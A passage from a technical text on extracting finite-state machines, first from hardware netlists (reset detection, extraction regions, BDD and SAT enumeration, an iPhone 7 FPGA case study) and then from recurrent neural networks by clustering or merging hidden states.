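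The netlist often shows the reset state directly, in the flip-flops' set and reset connections or, on a programmable chip, in their stored initial values. Other circuits reset through ordinary gates, and McElvain's patent *Methods and apparatuses for automatic extraction of finite state machines*, filed in 1998, gives a way to find this kind of reset. Let T(s, x, s′) be true when input x takes state s to state s′. The Consensus operator keeps the pairs (x, s′) for which T is true for every s, so each remaining pair gives an input and the state it forces the machine into from any state.

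In the modulo-3 circuit, neither value of x forces a single state, so this method finds no reset. If the circuit had another input r that set both bits to 0, Consensus would return r = 1 and state 00. McElvain's software does not extract a machine if it finds neither kind of reset.

The effect of a wrong starting state depends on the graph. Starting the modulo-3 search at 01 finds the same three states, but the resulting machine accepts strings whose number of 1s leaves a remainder of 2. In the protected AES core, a search that started in a dead-end state would find only dead-end states.

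### How much circuitry to include

Even a search from the right reset state can reach 11 if the analyst leaves out a gate. McElvain begins with what the patent calls the minimum extraction region: the state register and the gates on a path from its output back to its input. In the modulo-3 circuit, this region omits the inverter that turns x into NOT x, because no state bit feeds that inverter. The region therefore has two inputs, a in place of x and b in place of NOT x:

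- next q₁ = (a AND q₀) OR (b AND q₁)
- next q₀ = (a AND NOT q₁ AND NOT q₀) OR (b AND q₀)

In the whole circuit, a and b always differ, but the search tries all four combinations. When both are 1, state 01 moves to 11. When both are 0, every state moves to 00. The graph grows from three states and six arrows to four states and eleven arrows, and none of the additions can occur in the whole circuit.

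In the patent, McElvain describes a trade-off in how much circuitry to include in the region. Including too little admits states and transitions that cannot occur in the whole design, while including too much makes the analysis difficult or impractical. McElvain attributes many of these "phantom" states to a signal that splits, passes through different gates and enters the region in more than one place, as x does here.

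To fix this, McElvain's software follows the region's inputs backward to look for a better place to cut the wires. It gives each signal that crosses a cut a weight, which is lower if the designer named the signal, and chooses the cut with the lowest total. In the example, cutting just before the inverter replaces a and b with the single signal x, which removes the false transitions.

Sometimes several gates link a state machine's inputs, so that some input combinations never occur. For example, a 2-to-4 decoder has four output wires, and only one can be on at a time. If these wires feed a state machine, a search that ignores the decoder will try 16 combinations although only four can occur. McElvain suggests either including the decoder or adding a Boolean condition that excludes the impossible combinations. The condition is useful when including the gates would add many new inputs.

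Geist, Meade and colleagues (2023) use a simpler rule in *Improving FSM State Enumeration Performance for Hardware Security with RECUT and REFSM-SAT*. Their tool RECUT starts at the inputs of the state flip-flops and works backward, including every gate until it reaches another flip-flop or an input pin, so it would include the missing inverter. Its running time is proportional to the size of the circuit traced, and was under 150 milliseconds on the largest netlists they tested.

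RECUT still assumes that the flip-flops outside the state register can hold any combination of values, which isn't always true. Suppose the modulo-3 circuit first stored x in one flip-flop and NOT x in another. RECUT would stop at these two flip-flops, treat them as independent inputs and include 11 again. To exclude it, the analyst would have to trace the logic one clock tick further back or add the condition that the two flip-flops always differ.

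### Avoiding plain enumeration

A plain search evaluates many input combinations that lead to the same next state. Suppose that x comes from a comparator and equals 1 only when 16 input pins carry one particular pattern. The machine still has three states, each with two possible next states, but the search now takes 3 × 65,536 = 196,608 evaluations. All but three of these have x = 0.

One way to save work is to stop setting inputs as soon as the next state is certain. *Netlist Reverse Engineering for High-Level Functionality Reconstruction* (Meade, Zhang and Jin, 2016) introduced REFSM, a tool for people who need to check a bought-in design for malicious logic but have no trusted copy to compare it with. According to Geist and colleagues, REFSM skips inputs that can't affect the result. If one input to an AND gate is 0, for example, the others have no effect. In the comparator, the first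 wrong bit determines the result. That bit can be in any of 16 positions, and there is one more case with no wrong bits, so REFSM would need 17 cases per state instead of 65,536.

In the worst case, REFSM still has to try all 2^i input combinations. For example, if x were 1 exactly when an odd number of the 16 pins were on, x would always depend on every pin, and REFSM would have to try all 65,536 combinations. *NETA* (Meade, Portillo and colleagues, 2019) later introduced REFSM 2, which speeds up the search with a preparatory step that takes linear time.

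#### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents a Boolean function as a graph of yes-or-no tests. A reduced, ordered diagram always tests variables in the same order, combines identical parts and skips tests that don't affect the result. For the next value of q₁, the diagram tests x first, then q₀ if x = 1 or q₁ if x = 0. Its four paths cover all eight combinations of the three variables.

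How much this helps depends on how the program uses the diagrams. Fyrbiak and colleagues use them only to evaluate the next-state logic, and still go through every input combination. In *Highway to HAL*, Wallat, Albartus and colleagues (2019) use them in an open-source netlist tool to enumerate the states of moderately sized machines. They warn that the running time grows quickly with the size of the state register and the complexity of the feedback logic.

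The bigger saving comes from representing a whole set of states as one Boolean function. McElvain refers to this literature for a second operator, Smooth, which keeps the values of some variables for which at least one choice of the others makes a function true. If Rₖ is the set of states reachable in at most k steps, then

Rₖ₊₁(s′) = Rₖ(s′) OR [there are s and x such that Rₖ(s) AND T(s, x, s′)].

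For the modulo-3 circuit, R₀ = {00}, R₁ = {00, 01} and R₂ = {00, 01, 10}. R₃ is the same as R₂, so the search ends. Each step covers every state in the set and every input at once, with or without the comparator. The diagram also stays small when x checks whether an odd number of pins are 1, with about two tests per pin. But the size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the variables, and for some functions, such as the middle bits of a product, it grows exponentially with the number of variables under every order.

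#### Asking a solver for one transition at a time

A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula and either finds values for its variables that make it true or shows that none exist. REFSM-SAT, the second tool from Geist and colleagues, turns each gate into part of a Boolean formula. The formula has two variables for each state flip-flop, one for the current bit and another, D, for the next bit.

To find which states can follow 01, the program fixes q₁ = 0 and q₀ = 1 and runs the solver to find any solution. The solver might return 01 as the next state. The program then adds the clause (D₁ OR NOT D₀), which rules out that answer, and runs the solver again. This time the solver returns 10. After the program rules out 10 as well, the solver finds no solution, so 01 has exactly two possible next states.

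This takes one call for each arrow between two states, plus one unsuccessful call for each state. The modulo-3 circuit needs nine calls, compared with six evaluations in the plain search, but adding the 16-pin comparator doesn't increase the number of calls. A call can be slow in the worst case, though few were in the published tests.

REFSM-SAT records which states can follow which, but not all the inputs that cause each move. Its graph of the modulo-3 circuit is a ring of three states, each with an arrow to itself. A machine that counts 0s modulo 3 has the same unlabelled graph, so an analyst needs the full conditions, which REFSM finds, to tell the two machines apart.

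Geist and colleagues compared REFSM 2 with REFSM-SAT on 11 netlists, using both the full circuit and the part that RECUT selected. The table shows six of the netlists, with times in seconds. A condition is one set of input values that causes a transition.

| Design | Conditions per transition | REFSM 2, full | REFSM-SAT, full | REFSM 2, cut | REFSM-SAT, cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
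| cv32e40s processor core | unknown | unfinished after 4 days | 0.79 | unfinished after several days | 0.05 |
| ibex processor core | 5,590,000 | 2,214.52 | 0.31 | 594.59 | 0.13 |
| Ethernet transmitter | 10,400 | 18.08 | 0.11 | 17.99 | 0.11 |
| 8051 microcontroller | 14,300 | 14.52 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| s13207 benchmark | 1.29 | 0.09 | 13.80 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| s38417 benchmark | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

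The two tools found the same graph wherever REFSM 2 finished. On the 8051, both were much faster than plain enumeration would be. After RECUT, its machine had 3 state flip-flops and 39 inputs, so plain enumeration would need about 550 billion evaluations per state, whereas REFSM 2 took 0.15 seconds.

REFSM-SAT is sometimes slower than REFSM 2, and on the full s13207 netlist it took about 150 times as long. Transitions in that circuit had only 1.29 conditions on average, so REFSM 2 had few redundant cases to go through, while REFSM-SAT still had to call the solver for every transition. The solver is worth using when many inputs cause the same transition, as in the two processor cores.

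#### Working backward with test patterns

Chip manufacturers use automatic test-pattern generation to find inputs that would expose a defect, such as a wire stuck at 1. Nahiyan and colleagues adapted it to find the transitions into a chosen state. They add an XOR gate at each state flip-flop's input to compare the next bit with the corresponding bit of the target state, then combine the XOR outputs with an OR gate. The OR gate outputs 0 only if the next state equals the target. To test whether this output is stuck at 1, the software has to find a current state and an input that should set the output to 0, and these describe a transition into the target.

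The software can return many such patterns, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all. With the comparator attached, 65,536 patterns lead to state 01. In 65,535 of them the machine is already in 01 and stays there, and in only one it arrives from 00. A run that stopped after 100 patterns could easily miss the transition from 00. Nahiyan and colleagues report that a large enough number of patterns recovered the whole graph in their experiments on five controllers, one of which had 66 states.

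A backward search can also return unreachable states. For target 10, the software can correctly return state 11 with x = 1, because the added circuitry lets it set the current state to any value. The analyst then has to search forward through the finished graph to discard 11.

*FSMx-Ultra* (Kibria, Farahmandi and Tehranipoor, 2022) combines test-pattern generation with a graph-based search for the state flip-flops. It reports recovering every state machine in 14 open-source benchmark designs of varied size, under several state encodings. The preprint archive has listed the paper as withdrawn since April 2023.

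### Inputs that never occur and gates read wrongly

For a given netlist and set of flip-flops, a completed search with labelled transitions produces a machine that satisfies the homomorphism condition by construction. Its states are the flip-flop values, and its transitions come from evaluating the circuit's update for every input in every reachable state. The machine therefore agrees with the circuit on input strings of any length, which no set of test strings could establish. If the analyst misses a state flip-flop, however, the guarantee applies only to an altered circuit in which that bit can change freely at every step.

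The search also treats every input combination as possible at every step. If the rest of the chip never sends the modulo-3 circuit more than one 1 between resets, state 10 never occurs in use, though it belongs in the graph of the circuit on its own. To rule it out, the analyst must include the circuitry that produces x or know what inputs the chip receives in practice. This may not be necessary unless the analyst wants to know what the machine does in use rather than everything it could do.

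McElvain's software takes its netlist straight from a compiler, but an analyst with a finished chip has to reconstruct the netlist from microscope images of the chip's layers, and the result may contain errors. Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all netlist-analysis algorithms assume an error-free netlist, which they consider unrealistic for chips because the recovery process is so error-prone.

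A single error in the netlist can produce a wrong graph that looks reasonable. Suppose the image analysis mistakes the inverter on x for a plain wire, so that x replaces NOT x in both equations. From 00, a 1 now leads to 01, another 1 leads to 11, and further 1s leave the machine there. A 0 returns it to 00 from any state. The graph still has the correct number of reachable states, three, but the machine accepts the empty string and every string that ends in 0. The search cannot detect the mistake because it analyses the faulty netlist correctly. Running the real chip on 111 would reveal the error, because the chip accepts that string and the recovered machine rejects it.

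## Circuits whose control state and data are hard to separate

An exact search produces one machine for a given set of state flip-flops, but the analyst has to choose the set. If a controller waits for a counter or compares data, more than one choice can be correct.

A circuit that reads a push button might have a four-state controller and an 8-bit counter. The contacts bounce for a moment when someone presses or releases the button, so the circuit waits before it accepts a change. The input b is 1 while the contacts touch, and the output is 1 in the states Release? and Down. In the two checking states, Press? and Release?, the counter goes up by one at every tick and returns to 0 after 255.

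| State | Counter | Next state if b = 0 | Next state if b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0 | Up | Press? |
| Press? | 0–254 | Press? | Press? |
| Press? | 255 | Up | Down |
| Down | 0 | Release? | Down |
| Release? | 0–254 | Release? | Release? |
| Release? | 255 | Up | Down |

The controller needs two flip-flops and the counter eight, so together they can hold 1,024 values. A search from reset reaches 514 of them: Up and Down with the counter at 0, and each of the two checking states with all 256 counts. If the counter ran all the time, the search would reach all 1,024. Minimisation can't shrink the 514-state machine, because the count determines how soon the output can change.

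We can also describe the same circuit with only four states by treating the counter as external to the machine and adding an input f, which is 1 when the counter is at 255. The machine stays in a checking state while f = 0. When f = 1, it moves to Down if b = 1 and to Up if b = 0.

The state map for this description drops the count and keeps the controller's state. With b as the only input, the map fails the homomorphism condition, since a 1 keeps the controller in Press? at count 254 but moves it to Down at count 255. Adding f to the input fixes this, but f comes from a counter that the controller itself starts, and the four-state machine doesn't include that link. The machine therefore allows the controller to leave Press? after one tick or stay there forever, whereas the real circuit always stays for 256 ticks.

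Four states are better for understanding what the controller does, but describing its exact timing requires all 514. The Myhill–Nerode theorem doesn't determine which description to use, because it gives the smallest machine only after someone has chosen the inputs and outputs.

### One machine or several

Brunner traces this ambiguity to two choices that the definition of a finite-state machine leaves open. One is whether to read a group of flip-flops as a single machine or divide it into several. The answer depends on which parts can influence each other:

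| Relation between two parts | Paths between them | Example with the button controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | None | A counter that only makes a light blink |
| Partly independent | In one direction | A counter that always runs, and that the controller reads |
| Dependent | In both directions | A counter that the controller starts and then waits for |

In all three cases, the formal definition allows the circuit to be treated as one joint machine or as two connected machines. Each state of the joint machine is a pair, with one state from each part, so two independent parts with 4 and 256 states can produce 1,024 joint states. Treated as separate machines, the parts still have 4 and 256 states, and the state of one is an input to the other's transitions or outputs wherever the circuit connects them.

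Brunner considers it more reasonable to treat independent parts as two machines and dependent parts as one. Partly independent parts count as one machine if a path in one direction is enough to group two flip-flops together, and as two if the analyst requires paths in both directions.

By this rule, the button circuit is a single machine, because the controller and the counter influence each other. An analyst can still describe it with four states by leaving some flip-flops out of the state register and treating their values as inputs, even when those values depend on the state.

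### A machine that people can read

Brunner calls a machine human-readable if its state flip-flops are the ones that represent its states in the designer's source code. The definition assumes that every such flip-flop has some kind of feedback path and that, for any two of them, at least one can influence the other. A data flip-flop can also meet both conditions. A strongly connected component includes every flip-flop that can both influence and be influenced by the others in it, even if it holds data.

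Control state and data are hard to separate in b09, a benchmark circuit that receives data one bit at a time. Its controller has four states, encoded in two flip-flops. It checks the lowest bit of a 9-bit shift register and, in one state, whether the other eight bits match a second, 8-bit register. The controller also determines what both registers load next, so these 19 flip-flops all affect one another, directly or indirectly, and form one component.

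| Flip-flops treated as state | Number | States in the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state register in the source code | 2 | 4 |
| fastRELIC's selection after further filtering | 5 | 21 |
| fastRELIC's selection | 7 | 35 |
| The whole component | 19 | 262,401 |

The three larger machines, which Brunner extracted from the netlist, all contain the correct behaviour. They differ in how much data they include along with the control state.

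The definition is useful for scoring methods on circuits whose source code is available, but an analyst with an unknown chip can't apply it directly. It also depends on how the designer wrote the code. One designer might give the button circuit a four-valued state variable and a separate counter, and another might put both in one 10-bit variable. If both versions produced the same netlist, that netlist would have two different "correct" answers.

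#### Cleaning up a list of candidates

What an analyst can test is whether the candidate flip-flops are connected in the way the definition assumes. Similarity-based methods such as fastRELIC don't guarantee this, so Brunner developed a procedure to clean up their results:

1. Remove every flip-flop that has no feedback path.
2. Check each remaining pair for the required paths. If any are missing, add one to the fault count of both flip-flops.
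3. Remove the flip-flop with the most faults.
4. Reset the counts and repeat from step 2 until there are no faults.

The procedure has four versions. A pair may need a path in one direction or in both, and the paths may run through any flip-flops or only through those in the candidate set. The versions that restrict paths to the candidate set can also add flip-flops. If a candidate's feedback runs through flip-flops outside the set, the procedure adds those on the shortest such route. This is the only way it can recover state flip-flops that the original method missed.

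Brunner tested all four versions on fastRELIC's results for 21 designs, which have 171 state flip-flops between them. Added up over the designs, the errors were:

| Version | State flip-flops missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fastRELIC alone | 64 | 362 |
| One direction, any path | 64 | 304 |
| One direction, restricted paths | 60 | 281 |
| Both directions, any path | 80 | 236 |
| Both directions, restricted paths | 75 | 215 |

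One memory controller accounts for 51 of fastRELIC's 64 misses, and no version recovered more than one of those 51. In other circuits, requiring paths in both directions removes more data but also loses more of the real state. In a hashing core and the benchmark cr_div, fastRELIC found the whole state register along with a larger group of connected data flip-flops. The strict versions kept the larger group and discarded the entire state register.

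Brunner suggests starting with the mildest version, which did not worsen the results for any design, and trying a stricter one if the resulting machine looks unreasonable. This is sensible, but it relies on the analyst to recognise an unreasonable machine.

The procedure can sometimes separate several machines as well. An encryption design in the tests had four, and fastRELIC put all their flip-flops in one set. Brunner ran the strict versions on this set, then again on the flip-flops they had removed, and so on. This produced six sets, four of which contained one machine each. In a processor benchmark with two machines, no version could separate them because they were too strongly connected.

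### Looking for counters in the finished graph

Fyrbiak and colleagues look for counters later, once the search has produced a state-transition graph. A counter normally moves to its next value whatever the input, so it produces long runs of states with only one successor each. Their program looks for runs that begin just after a branch, or where several arrows meet, and end at a state with more than one successor. It then removes every flip-flop whose value changes during such a run, on the assumption that only counters change there.

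This works well on the button circuit. The state Up has two successors, so a run begins at Press? with the counter at 0. The run continues until the counter reaches 255, when the next state again depends on b. All eight counter bits change during the run and the two controller bits don't, so the program removes the counter and keeps the controller. The run through Release? gives the same result.

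Fyrbiak and colleagues found a real controller of this kind in an AES encryption core. It has four states and a counter that the source code allows to run from 0 to 255. But in the state that uses the counter for the initial key calculations, it normally stops at 1 for encryption and at 9 for decryption with a 128-bit key. Designers do build counters into control logic, though Fyrbiak and colleagues consider it bad practice and report that their program separates the counter from the control logic.

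The assumption fails when a controller follows a fixed sequence. If it always goes through Load, Compute and Store, one tick each, its state bits change regardless of the input, and the program removes them as a counter. The program also failed on AES and SHA-3 cores to which Fyrbiak and colleagues had added dead-end states. The machine moves among these states regardless of the input, and the program classified none of the real state flip-flops as state. They suggest using this result as a sign that a circuit contains such dead ends, but an ordinary fixed sequence could produce the same result.

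The program can also miss counters. In the modulo-3 machine, every state has two possible successors because the count goes up only when x = 1. The machine therefore has no input-independent runs, so the program would keep both flip-flops as state. The analyst probably wants that for this machine, but the program would also keep the flip-flops of a data counter with an enable input, for the same reason.

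Even when the method works, it needs the full graph first. If the button circuit had a 32-bit counter, the search would have to visit more than eight billion states for the two checking states alone before the program could recognise the counter. The wiring sometimes makes it possible to separate control state from data earlier. In the UART's group of 16 flip-flops, for example, Fyrbiak and colleagues could pick out the transmitter's two state flip-flops because all 16 depended on them.

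### The chip behind the iPhone 7's home button

In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the workings of a commercial chip without access to its source code. The iPhone 7's home button doesn't move, so the phone imitates a click by vibrating. A small FPGA, a chip that loads its circuit from a configuration file, controls the vibration. Klix and colleagues took the file from the phone's firmware, where Apple stores it unencrypted, and converted it into a netlist of 5,046 gates, 1,342 of them flip-flops. They then split many of the FPGA's look-up tables into simpler gates, removed duplicates and buffers, and later counted 5,496 gates.

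The team recovered most of the data path by static analysis, which examines the netlist without running it. Adders and counters on this type of FPGA use chains of special carry gates, so the team could find them from the wiring and confirm their function with a solver. This avoids computing a state graph just to find the counters. To find registers, they looked for flip-flops with the same neighbours and control signals, and to find multiplexers, they looked for shared select signals.

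| Part of the circuit | Structures found | Gates | How |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 35 | 692 | Automatically |
| Registers | 118 | 1,342 | Automatically |
| Multiplexers | 160 | 1,217 | Automatically |
| Other data-path modules | not given | 688 | By hand |
| Control logic | not given | 631 | By hand |

Together these make up 4,570 gates, or 83% of the netlist. Klix and colleagues had no original design to compare this with, so 83% is the share of gates they assigned, whether correctly or not.

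The control logic was much harder. The team could tell from a flip-flop's effect on select and enable inputs that it was probably part of the control logic, but not which state machine it belonged to. The machines were so interwoven that the team often couldn't separate them even by hand. The chip's behaviour also depended on external data and instructions, which aren't available to a static analysis.

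Strongly connected components didn't help either. The netlist had 55 of them, but 48 contained three gates or fewer, and one contained more than 5,000. A loop between control and data puts both in the same component. In the button circuit, for example, the controller starts the counter, and the counter's output determines when the controller changes state. With enough such loops, one component can contain nearly the whole chip.

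Karadağ and colleagues write in their survey that real designs often collapse into a single large component, and they criticise methods that assume the control machine has a small, separate one. They cite only the study by Klix and colleagues, which is weak evidence that this happens often. Brunner's benchmarks provide some more evidence. The component matched the state register exactly in 8 of 22 designs, but in cr_div it contained 2,060 of the design's 4,172 flip-flops, only four of which held the control state. In a smaller benchmark, b12, it contained 101 of 119 flip-flops, with five holding the state. The problem therefore isn't limited to Apple's chip, though how common it is in commercial designs remains unclear.

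### Running the netlist on recorded signals

Klix and colleagues eventually stopped trying to separate the machines and observed them running instead. They built a small adapter board between the FPGA and the phone's circuit board, and used it to record the signals entering and leaving the chip. They then fed the recorded inputs to a simulation of the netlist, where they could read every flip-flop's value at every clock tick.

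The simulation showed that four multiply-and-add units did almost all the calculations. A state machine controlled each unit and took it through a repeating sequence of operations. To work out what a given step calculated, the team did the following:

1. Read the unit's control inputs to see which operation it was performing.
2. Follow each operand backward. At a multiplexer, use the select signal's current value to see which input it came from.
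3. At a register, go back to the tick when the circuit last wrote to it, and continue from there.
4. Stop at a memory, a communication interface or another multiply-and-add unit.

They recorded where the operands came from and ignored their values, which gave them general equations rather than a list of numbers. From these they wrote a Python script that reproduced the chip's calculations. A signal-processing expert could then identify the calculations as those of a feedback controller, which compares the motor's movement with the intended movement and corrects the difference.

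The main advantage of simulation is that it covers only states the chip actually enters, whereas a static search also covers inputs that the rest of the phone never produces. Klix and colleagues also didn't need to find the boundaries between the machines, because they could observe what all of them did together. They say the simulation handled complex state machines that their functional analysis could not, and that they no longer had to analyse the control logic statically.

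The team also used the recordings to check the netlist and the Python script. If the simulated netlist produces the same outputs as the real chip, it is probably right, at least in the parts that the recording exercised. Errors were a concern because 36 wires in the extracted netlist had lacked a source or a destination, and the team had repaired them by hand.

However, the method provides no information about behaviour that wasn't recorded. Suppose an analyst records the button circuit while someone presses the button ten times, holding it for a second each time. If a second is much longer than 256 ticks and the contacts settle before each check ends, the controller repeatedly goes through Up, Press?, Down and Release? in order. It never goes from Press? straight back to Up, as it would after a very short tap. A machine built from this trace would match every recorded output but lack that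 transition.

Chalmers's objection to the rock example applies here, because a machine must have the right transitions for cases that never came up as well as for those that did. Once the gap is known, an analyst with a netlist can simulate a short tap and see what the gates do, which someone with only the trace cannot. Checking the answer then requires the real chip, because the trace contains no output for that input. In a circuit with 1,342 flip-flops, the harder problem is thinking to try a short tap.

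## Dividing a recurrent network's hidden space into states

A flip-flop stores 0 or 1, so once an analyst has identified the right flip-flops, a circuit's states are already distinct. A recurrent network's hidden vector consists of real numbers, and two strings seldom produce exactly the same vector, even if the task treats them alike. To extract a small machine, the analyst must decide which vectors count as the same state.

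*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the comparison between recurrent networks and automata to Cleeremans and colleagues in 1989, among others. It credits Giles and colleagues, in papers of 1991 and 1992, with the idea of grouping hidden vectors into states. Most later methods follow the same outline:

1. Train a network to accept or reject strings according to a known regular language.
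2. Run it on a set of strings and record the hidden vector after each symbol.
3. Divide the space of hidden vectors into cells, and treat each cell that contains a recorded vector as a state.
4. For each state and input symbol, record which cell the network moves to.
5. Make the cell with the starting vector the start state, and mark a cell as accepting if the network accepts most of the strings that lead there.
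6. Minimise the resulting machine.

The division into cells serves as the state map φ, which sends each vector to the cell that contains it.

Giles and colleagues used a grid that splits each hidden unit's range into q intervals. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with q = 2 and a cut at 0.5, in which the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls in cell 100. A network with N units has up to q^N cells, which is more than a billion for 30 units and q = 2. The network visits only some of them, but as the number of cells grows, each tends to contain fewer recorded vectors and transitions.

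Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied the quality of the machines this kind of procedure produces. The algorithm they used could extract several automata consistent with the same training strings, so an analyst also needs a way to choose among them.

### When one cell contains two states

Suppose a network with two hidden units has learned the modulo-3 language perfectly. Reading a 0 leaves its vector unchanged. We cut each unit's range at 0.5 and record these vectors:

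| String | Remainder | Hidden vector | Cell | Cell after another 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty | 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | 00 | 01 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.3, 0.9) | 01 | 01 |
| 11 | 2 | (0.4, 0.6) | 01 | 00 |
| 111 | 0 | (0.1, 0.2) | 00 | 01 |

Cell 01 contains vectors for remainders 1 and 2. When the network reads another 1, the vector (0.3, 0.9) moves within the cell, but (0.4, 0.6) moves to cell 00. The homomorphism condition requires φ(F(h, 1)) = δ(01, 1) for both vectors. The left side is 01 for the first and 00 for the second, so no transition rule δ can satisfy the condition. An analyst can find such conflicts without knowing the correct automaton, by searching the recordings for two vectors that share a cell but move to different cells on the same input.

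Extraction programs often resolve the conflict without reporting it. Wang and colleagues count the recorded transitions and keep the most frequent one for each state and symbol. In the example, every move from remainder 2 to 0 follows an earlier move from 1 to 2, so moves from 2 to 0 can never outnumber moves from 1 to 2. Unless the two are tied, the program keeps the arrow from cell 01 to itself. The extracted machine then accepts only strings with no 1s, although it still agrees with the network on 684 of the 1,024 strings of length 10. Its transition table is deterministic, so the conflict is visible only if the analyst also reports how many transitions the program discarded.

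A breadth-first search like the one for circuits can also miss the conflict. If it continues from only the first vector it finds in each cell, it never tries (0.4, 0.6) and builds the same wrong machine. Wang and colleagues note that breadth-first searches give fairly consistent tables but require a lot of computation when the alphabet is large.

A finer grid with three equal intervals per unit solves the problem here, because it puts the vectors for the three remainders in different cells. A grid that is too fine usually does less harm than one that is too coarse. If the network's vector after 111111 were (0.1, 0.4), remainder 0 would be split between two cells, but minimisation could merge them as long as the recordings covered their transitions.

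### Clusters and the Tomita grammars

K-means clustering fits the cells to the recorded vectors. It starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The number of cells no longer grows with the number of units, but the analyst has to choose K. In the example, K = 2 would again put remainders 1 and 2 together, because their vectors are closest to each other, while K = 3 would separate them.

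Researchers usually test extraction methods on seven languages that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982, known as the Tomita grammars:

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | States in the minimal DFA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | Repetitions of 10 | 3 |
| 3 | An odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | No 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
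| 6 | The number of 0s minus the number of 1s is divisible by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of which may be missing | 5 |

Like the running example, Grammar 6 has a machine with three states in a ring, but a 0 moves the machine one step backward instead of leaving it in place.

In their 2017 study, Wang and colleagues trained second-order networks, in which each input symbol has its own matrix for updating the hidden vector, much as a DFA's transition table has a separate column of next states for each symbol. For each grammar, they trained ten networks with different random starting vectors and applied k-means with every K from 3 to 15, giving 130 extractions. They counted an extraction as successful if the automaton classified every test string correctly. The success rate ranged from 50% for grammar 3 to 100% for grammar 1 and averaged 75%.

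Many of the failures were unavoidable because K was sometimes smaller than the number of states. The training data also contained no strings shorter than three symbols, so the extracted machines needed extra states. The machine for grammar 3, for example, had six states instead of five. When K was below about 8, accuracy was poor on most grammars and varied a lot between runs. With a larger K, the random starting vector made little difference. Wang and colleagues present this as an answer to John Kolen's 1994 objection that extraction is sensitive to initial conditions, but it doesn't show whether the cells reflect real discreteness in the network.

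#### A better machine than the network

The study also found automata that did better than the networks they came from. After ten epochs (passes through the training data), a network for grammar 3 classified 99% of short test strings correctly, but only about 9% of strings with 200 symbols. The automaton extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly. (The heading of the results table calls these figures errors, but the text treats them as accuracies.)

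Wang and colleagues suggest that extraction could therefore help with long strings. That makes sense if the goal is a good classifier, but as a description of the network, the automaton is wrong on about 91% of the long strings. Clustering may have removed small deviations that build up over many steps and are part of the network's behavior.

In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained more than 3,000 networks and stopped some of them early, once accuracy passed 85%. Clustering still produced automata with about as many states as the correct ones, and it was more stable than a query-based method. But they extracted five automata from each network and kept the one that did best on the task, which favours automata that match the correct language over those that match the network.

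#### Do some networks have clearer states?

In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared second-order networks with Elman networks (the simplest kind), MI-RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. LSTMs and GRUs use gates to control what they keep and what they replace.

They also measured how difficult each grammar is. If a share r of the strings of length N is in the language, their measure is the upper limit of

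1 + log₂(r(1 − r))/N

as N grows. It is 0 for grammars 1, 2 and 7, which accept few strings, between 0 and 1 for grammars 3 and 4, and 1 for grammars 5 and 6. The modulo-3 language also scores 1, because r approaches 1/3. In these hardest languages, changing a single symbol is typically enough to turn an accepted string into a rejected one or the reverse, so a network can't ignore any part of the input.

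All the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training strings. On the easier grammars, all types gave good automata when K was large enough. On grammars 5 and 6, only second-order networks and MI-RNNs, which approximate them, produced any fully correct automata, although another passage in the paper includes MI-RNNs among the failures on grammar 5. Wang and colleagues suggest that LSTMs and GRUs may not keep their states in separate regions, and that their gates may help distinguish the states.

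The LSTM failures have another possible explanation. LSTMs carry a second vector, the cell state, from one step to the next. If the clustering used only the hidden vector, it left out part of the network's memory, as a circuit analysis does if it misses a state flip-flop. This can't explain the failures of GRUs, which have no such vector.

Later results also make it doubtful that the type of network was the main problem. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) applied k-means to Elman networks and recovered the correct automata for grammars 1 to 6, including the two on which Elman networks had failed. Their setup differed in several ways, any of which could have mattered. They used 100 hidden units, K = 20 and 100,000 training strings, each with a correct answer after every symbol, and they kept training after the networks had reached perfect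 accuracy.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis used k-means only as a baseline. Their own method, state merging, doesn't need the number of states in advance. It starts with far too many and combines them:

1. Run the network on a sample of short strings, and record its hidden vector and its decision to accept or reject after every prefix.
2. Build a prefix tree, with one state for each prefix. Strings that start the same way share states until they diverge.
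3. Compare pairs of states. Merge two if the network made the same decision for both and the cosine of the angle between their vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number.
4. To merge them, delete one state and transfer its arrows to the other, which keeps its own vector.
5. If the result is nondeterministic, convert it to a DFA. Then minimise it.

For the modulo-3 language, the string 1111 gives a chain of five states: the empty string, 1, 11, 111 and 1111. Merging 111 into the empty string creates an arrow from 11 back to the start. Merging 1111 into 1 then leaves a ring of three states, which can process any number of 1s instead of the original chain's maximum of four.

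If κ is too large, the method might also merge 1 and 11, since the network rejects both. The merged state then has two arrows for the input 1, one to itself and one to the start, which is the same problem as the inconsistent cell. A nondeterministic machine accepts a string if any path through it does, so this one accepts 11, which the network rejected. A merge that makes the machine nondeterministic can therefore change its answers on the sampled strings, although Merrill and Tsilivis write that merging only states with the same decision preserves them. In their test on grammar 2, κ = 0.5 produced a machine that accepted only the empty string. A very small κ produced a correct machine with many redundant states, which minimisation then removed.

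They normally used κ = 0.01, which suits their networks well. Each hidden unit has a value between −1 and 1, and training often pushes this value close to −1 or 1. If all 100 units were at −1 or 1, two vectors that differed in a single unit would have a cosine of 0.98. A threshold of 0.99 would therefore merge only identical vectors, which can't lead to conflicting transitions.

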